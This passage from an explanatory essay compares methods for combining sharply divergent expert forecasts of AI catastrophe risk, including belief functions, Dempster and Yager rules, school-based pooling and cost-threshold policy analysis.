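| Expert 14 | 3.6% | 86.4% | 10% |
| Average of all 16 | 23.4% | 65.3% | 11.2% |

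More than a quarter of the 23.4% in the last row comes from Expert 5, who was certain of mild warming. Someone who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that climate scientists in general gave mild warming about a one in four chance.

The same procedure would mostly suit AI risk, but Morgan doubts that predictive expertise exists on questions that depend mainly on how people and societies behave. His doubt applies strongly to AI risk because a catastrophe would depend on what companies and governments do as well as on the technology. A neat display of expert forecasts may therefore make guesses look like knowledge.

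A report that leaves out the combined number should still include other numbers. Morgan reports that when members of the executive committee of a scientific board advising the US Environmental Protection Agency had to give the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers spanned four orders of magnitude. A summary stating only that some experts consider catastrophe likely and others don't would likewise leave readers guessing what probabilities the experts have in mind.

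### Earthquake panels

Engineers who assess earthquake hazards also rely on experts with rival models, but they need one answer because a building has to withstand some definite amount of shaking. In the 1990s Robert Budnitz and colleagues designed a procedure for them, which CCSP outlines:

1. Specialists who favor a particular model present it to a panel and defend it in debate.
2. The panelists act as evaluators, who must consider the whole range of models and not argue for their own.
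3. The panelists then act as integrators, advising on how to represent the position of the scientific community as a whole.
4. A technical facilitator interviews the panelists individually, runs the group discussions and builds a full probability distribution with their help.
5. The facilitator and the panel defend the result together.

The procedure does combine opinions, but panelists describe the spread of views among informed colleagues, not just their own. A panelist who trusts one model can still report that a third of those colleagues trust another. On AI risk, a member of the concerned camp could describe a distribution with one cluster around 20% and another around 0.1% without giving up her own forecast.

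The 2023 project suggests that the camps could do the first half of this, because each group listed the other's arguments fairly well. It is unknown whether they could agree on how much support each view deserves. The procedure takes each expert weeks or more, but that need not rule it out, since the median skeptic in the 2023 project worked 80 hours. A bigger difference is that earthquake experts can check their models against records of past earthquakes.

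### Belief and Plausibility

Another way to keep disagreement visible is to replace the single probability with two numbers. Lohn (2026) recommends this for AI in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the rest. Only one side certainly has a star, so your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you judge by the three sides you have seen, you might put the probability at 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and it would close if you saw the other three sides.

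For AI risk, an expert's view becomes a triplet of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. A policymaker gets an expert's triplet by asking how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against, and whatever remains is ignorance.

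Answers to the extra question could show that the camps disagree about something other than what their probabilities suggest. Lohn's example uses the 2023 groups' initial probabilities of 25% and 0.1%. The concerned group's triplet might be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the skeptics' [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. In each case, dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives the stated probability. Both groups would see equally little evidence for catastrophe and differ only over how much evidence there is against it. This is a mathematical possibility, and Lohn expects the real groups to differ on the evidence for catastrophe too.

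### Two rules for combining triplets

Lohn's worked example has two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If both are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies the experts' numbers in every combination:

- both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- they contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

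Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict of 0.29 and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Plausibility is also 4.2% because no ignorance remains. Under Yager's rule, she counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 32%.

The results depend heavily on how the analyst fills in the triplets. In the last case below, she considers each expert only 30% reliable, so she multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and counts the other 0.7 as ignorance:

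| What the experts' other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

For the running example with no ignorance, the triplets are [0.2, 0.8, 0] and [0.0012, 0.9988, 0]. Agreement on catastrophe has a weight of 0.00024, agreement on no catastrophe has 0.799, and conflict has 0.2007. Dempster's rule gives a 0.03% probability of catastrophe. Yager's rule gives catastrophe a Belief of 0.024% and a Plausibility of 20.1%.

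Dempster's rule gives a quarter of the skeptics' own figure because it treats the camps as independent witnesses. If two strangers saw an event from different places and both doubt that it was a robbery, their doubts reinforce each other. The rule combines the camps' 80% and 99.88% certainty of survival in the same way. The result is the same as extremizing the geometric pool away from 50% by a factor of 2, which is unjustified for camps that had studied the same arguments.

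Lohn recommends a different method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who have judged the same evidence. When the triplets contain no ignorance, this method is the same as geometric pooling, so it again gives the camps a combined estimate of 1.7%.

Yager's interval comes closer to describing the disagreement, but its lower end, a Belief of 0.024%, is well below the typical skeptic's estimate because it covers only the cases in which both camps point to catastrophe. Lohn warns against always reading Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper limits on a probability. For most purposes, the original pair of estimates, 0.12% and 20%, is easier to explain and contains more information.

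If the analyst adds ignorance by treating both camps as 30% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 4.3%, more than a hundred times the earlier figure, and a Plausibility of 54%. No record exists from which she could estimate that reliability.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give varied and even paradoxical results. In a well-known example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one expert assigns 90% to outcome A and 10% to C, while another assigns 90% to B and 10% to C. Dempster's rule puts all the weight on C because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible, even though both think it unlikely. Treating each expert as 99.9% reliable lowers C's share to 85%, and treating each as 80% reliable lowers it to 10.5%.

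Experts also have less practice at stating Belief than probability, and Lohn concedes that their answers may be less accurate. He favors the two extra questions mainly because they make people say how much they don't know. A policymaker can ask these questions without using either combination rule.

### Combining within schools of thought, then across them

Ha-Duong used the same theory to keep schools of thought apart, and tried his method on the 16 climate interviews. He objected to averaging because it gives more weight to views that more experts hold, whereas a theory should stand or fall on its merits. The analyst instead combines the experts in two stages, with a different rule for each:

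1. She turns each expert's probabilities into a vaguer set of beliefs. Ha-Duong assumes that experts are less sure than their exact figures suggest, so he picks the least committed beliefs that would lead them to make the same bets.
2. She sorts the experts into schools. Ha-Duong had four: three experts who allowed for both cooling and extreme warming, four who allowed for extreme warming only, eight who ruled out both extremes, and Expert 5 alone.
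3. Within each school, she assumes that everyone is reliable but that they share evidence. When two experts have evidence for the same conclusion, she keeps the stronger of the two weights and doesn't add them.
4. Across schools, she assumes that at least one is right, without deciding which. The result leaves open whatever any school leaves open.

The two AI camps each give a single probability and assign no weight to ignorance, so the last step gives the same range as Yager's rule, 0.024% to 20.1%.

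For climate sensitivity, the method gave values below 1.5 °C and values between 1.5 and 4.5 °C each a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of 100%. Values above 4.5 °C had a Plausibility of 61%. Expert 5's certainty was enough to keep very low values fully plausible.

Research since then has put the likely range at about 2.6 to 3.9 °C, inside the band to which the plain average gave 65%. The average was therefore more useful here, but this is only one case, and the majority happened to be right. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) lists the evidence that now constrains the value, including traces of past climates, understanding of physical processes and recent observations. Researchers made progress by accumulating such evidence, and nothing comparable yet exists for AI catastrophe.

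As with two-stage pooling, the result depends on how the experts are grouped. When Ha-Duong merged the first two schools, the Plausibility of more than 4.5 °C fell from 61% to 15%. He had sorted the experts by their answers, but suggests that social scientists could group them better by studying who publishes with whom, analyzing interview transcripts, or asking the experts themselves. If the schools are clear in advance, an organizer can pick one expert to represent each.

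The method fails if it skips the first step and uses the experts' probabilities unchanged. The experts within the three larger schools then contradicted one another so much that most of those schools' weight canceled out. Nobody contradicted Expert 5 in this way, so the method gave that expert's view a Belief of at least 79%. The AI camps would face a similar problem, since forecasts also differ widely within each camp.

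### The probabilist reply

Many statisticians reject the idea of putting ranges around a probability. According to the climate guide, people usually do this because they mistakenly imagine a true probability that they know only roughly. But a probability already expresses uncertainty, so being uncertain about it rarely adds anything useful.

CCSP allows one exception. Suppose a specialist and a near-novice both give an event a 30% chance. It helps to know that more information would hardly change the specialist's figure but might change the novice's a lot. A probabilist can express Lohn's "ignorance" as the amount by which someone expects to revise a forecast. The 2023 project's conditional forecasts measured this amount without any new theory.

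Others answer that one probability does not always capture what a person knows. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins. No single probability explains this, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn. Millner, Calel and colleagues built a similar test around climate sensitivity in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* and concluded that existing interview studies may understate how uncertain climate experts are.

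Ellsberg's example shows how people choose, and a probabilist can still call those choices mistaken. But that dispute is about whether one person should give a range instead of a single probability. The 20% and 0.12% figures come from different people, so even a strict probabilist can report both.

### Deciding with two numbers

A policymaker with two forecasts can begin by asking which decisions they affect. An action is worth taking if the risk is high enough for its expected benefit to exceed its cost:

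minimum risk = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss from a catastrophe)

Suppose she values the loss from an existential catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, less than ten years of world output, and considers four policies that would each cut the risk by a tenth. These are invented numbers:

| Cost of the policy | Minimum risk | At the concerned camp's 20% | At the skeptical camp's 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
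| $10 billion | 0.01% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | Worth it | Just worth it |
| $1 trillion | 1% | Worth it | Not worth it |
| $30 trillion | 30% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

She can adopt the first two policies and reject the fourth without deciding which camp to believe. Outside testing of new AI models or mandatory incident reports might be cheap enough to belong in the first group, while a worldwide halt lasting decades might belong in the last. The camps' disagreement affects her choice only for policies that cost between $120 billion and $20 trillion.

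The third policy is justified at a risk of 1% or more, so whether it is justified depends on which camp is right. Adopting it brings a net gain of $19 trillion if the concerned camp is right and a net loss of $0.88 trillion if the skeptics are.

Her values can also settle the matter. If she counts future generations as well and puts the loss ten times higher, the minimum risk for the third policy falls to 0.1%, and the policy is justified even at the skeptics' figure. So she and a colleague may agree about the risk and still disagree about the policy. The share of the risk that a policy would remove deserves the same scrutiny, because the camps may disagree about whether the policy would work.

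When the choice of policy depends on which camp is right, the policymaker can also wait for evidence, as in the adaptive strategies that Keith recommended. She could prepare the third policy now and adopt it if evaluators report the dangerous abilities described in the 2023 project's best shared crux. That finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate to 1%, so both camps' estimates would then justify the policy. The concerned camp would object that it may be too late by then, so she should first take any inexpensive steps that shorten the delay.

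Reporting two figures has a political drawback. Ha-Duong warns that when experts disagree, policymakers tend to focus on the results that suit their interests, and the press tends to present every issue as having two sides. A government that dislikes regulation could quote only the 0.12%, and a campaign group only the 20%. Publishing the minimum risk that would justify each policy before collecting the forecasts helps, as does stating how many people each camp contains and how the organizers chose them.

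### Whether every decision implies a probability

An obvious objection is that the policymaker must finally adopt the third policy or not, and will then have acted as if the risk were some particular number. For simple rules the objection is largely correct. The table shows how three rules would work for policies like those above:

| Rule | Adopts policies costing up to | Same as believing |
|---|---|---|
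| Act only if both camps' figures justify it | $120 billion | 0.12% |
| Choose whatever keeps the worst possible regret smallest | $10.06 trillion | 10.06% |
| Act if either camp's figure justifies it | $20 trillion | 20% |

Regret is how much worse off she would be than if she had known which camp was right. For the $1 trillion policy, the worst regret is $0.88 trillion if she adopts it and $19 trillion if she rejects it, so she adopts it. With two camps and a yes-or-no choice, this rule always leads to the same decision as a linear pool that weights the camps equally, even though it has no explicit weights.

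Belief functions also lead back to averaging the camps' probabilities. Philippe Smets built a version of the theory, described in *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (2013), in which people hold beliefs in one form and convert them into a probability only when they have to decide. The conversion splits ignorance evenly among the possible outcomes. Applied to Yager's result for the camps, it gives 0.024% plus half of 20.07%, or 10.06%. For any two probabilities, Yager's rule followed by this conversion gives their arithmetic mean.

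Other ways of converting the two numbers into one probability give different results. Cobb and Shenoy rescale the Plausibilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe so that they add up to 1, which gives 16.7%. Lohn's formula divides the certainty for catastrophe by the total certainty for and against it, which gives 0.03%. So people who start with two numbers still have to choose weights, but they can wait until they know what the decision is.

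A single decision also reveals much less than an exact probability would. If the policymaker adopts the third policy, others learn only that she puts the risk at 1% or more. With linear pooling, she would reach 1% by giving the concerned camp just 4.4% of the weight. If she publishes both camps' figures with her decision, a successor who trusts the skeptics more can see which of her policies to reconsider.
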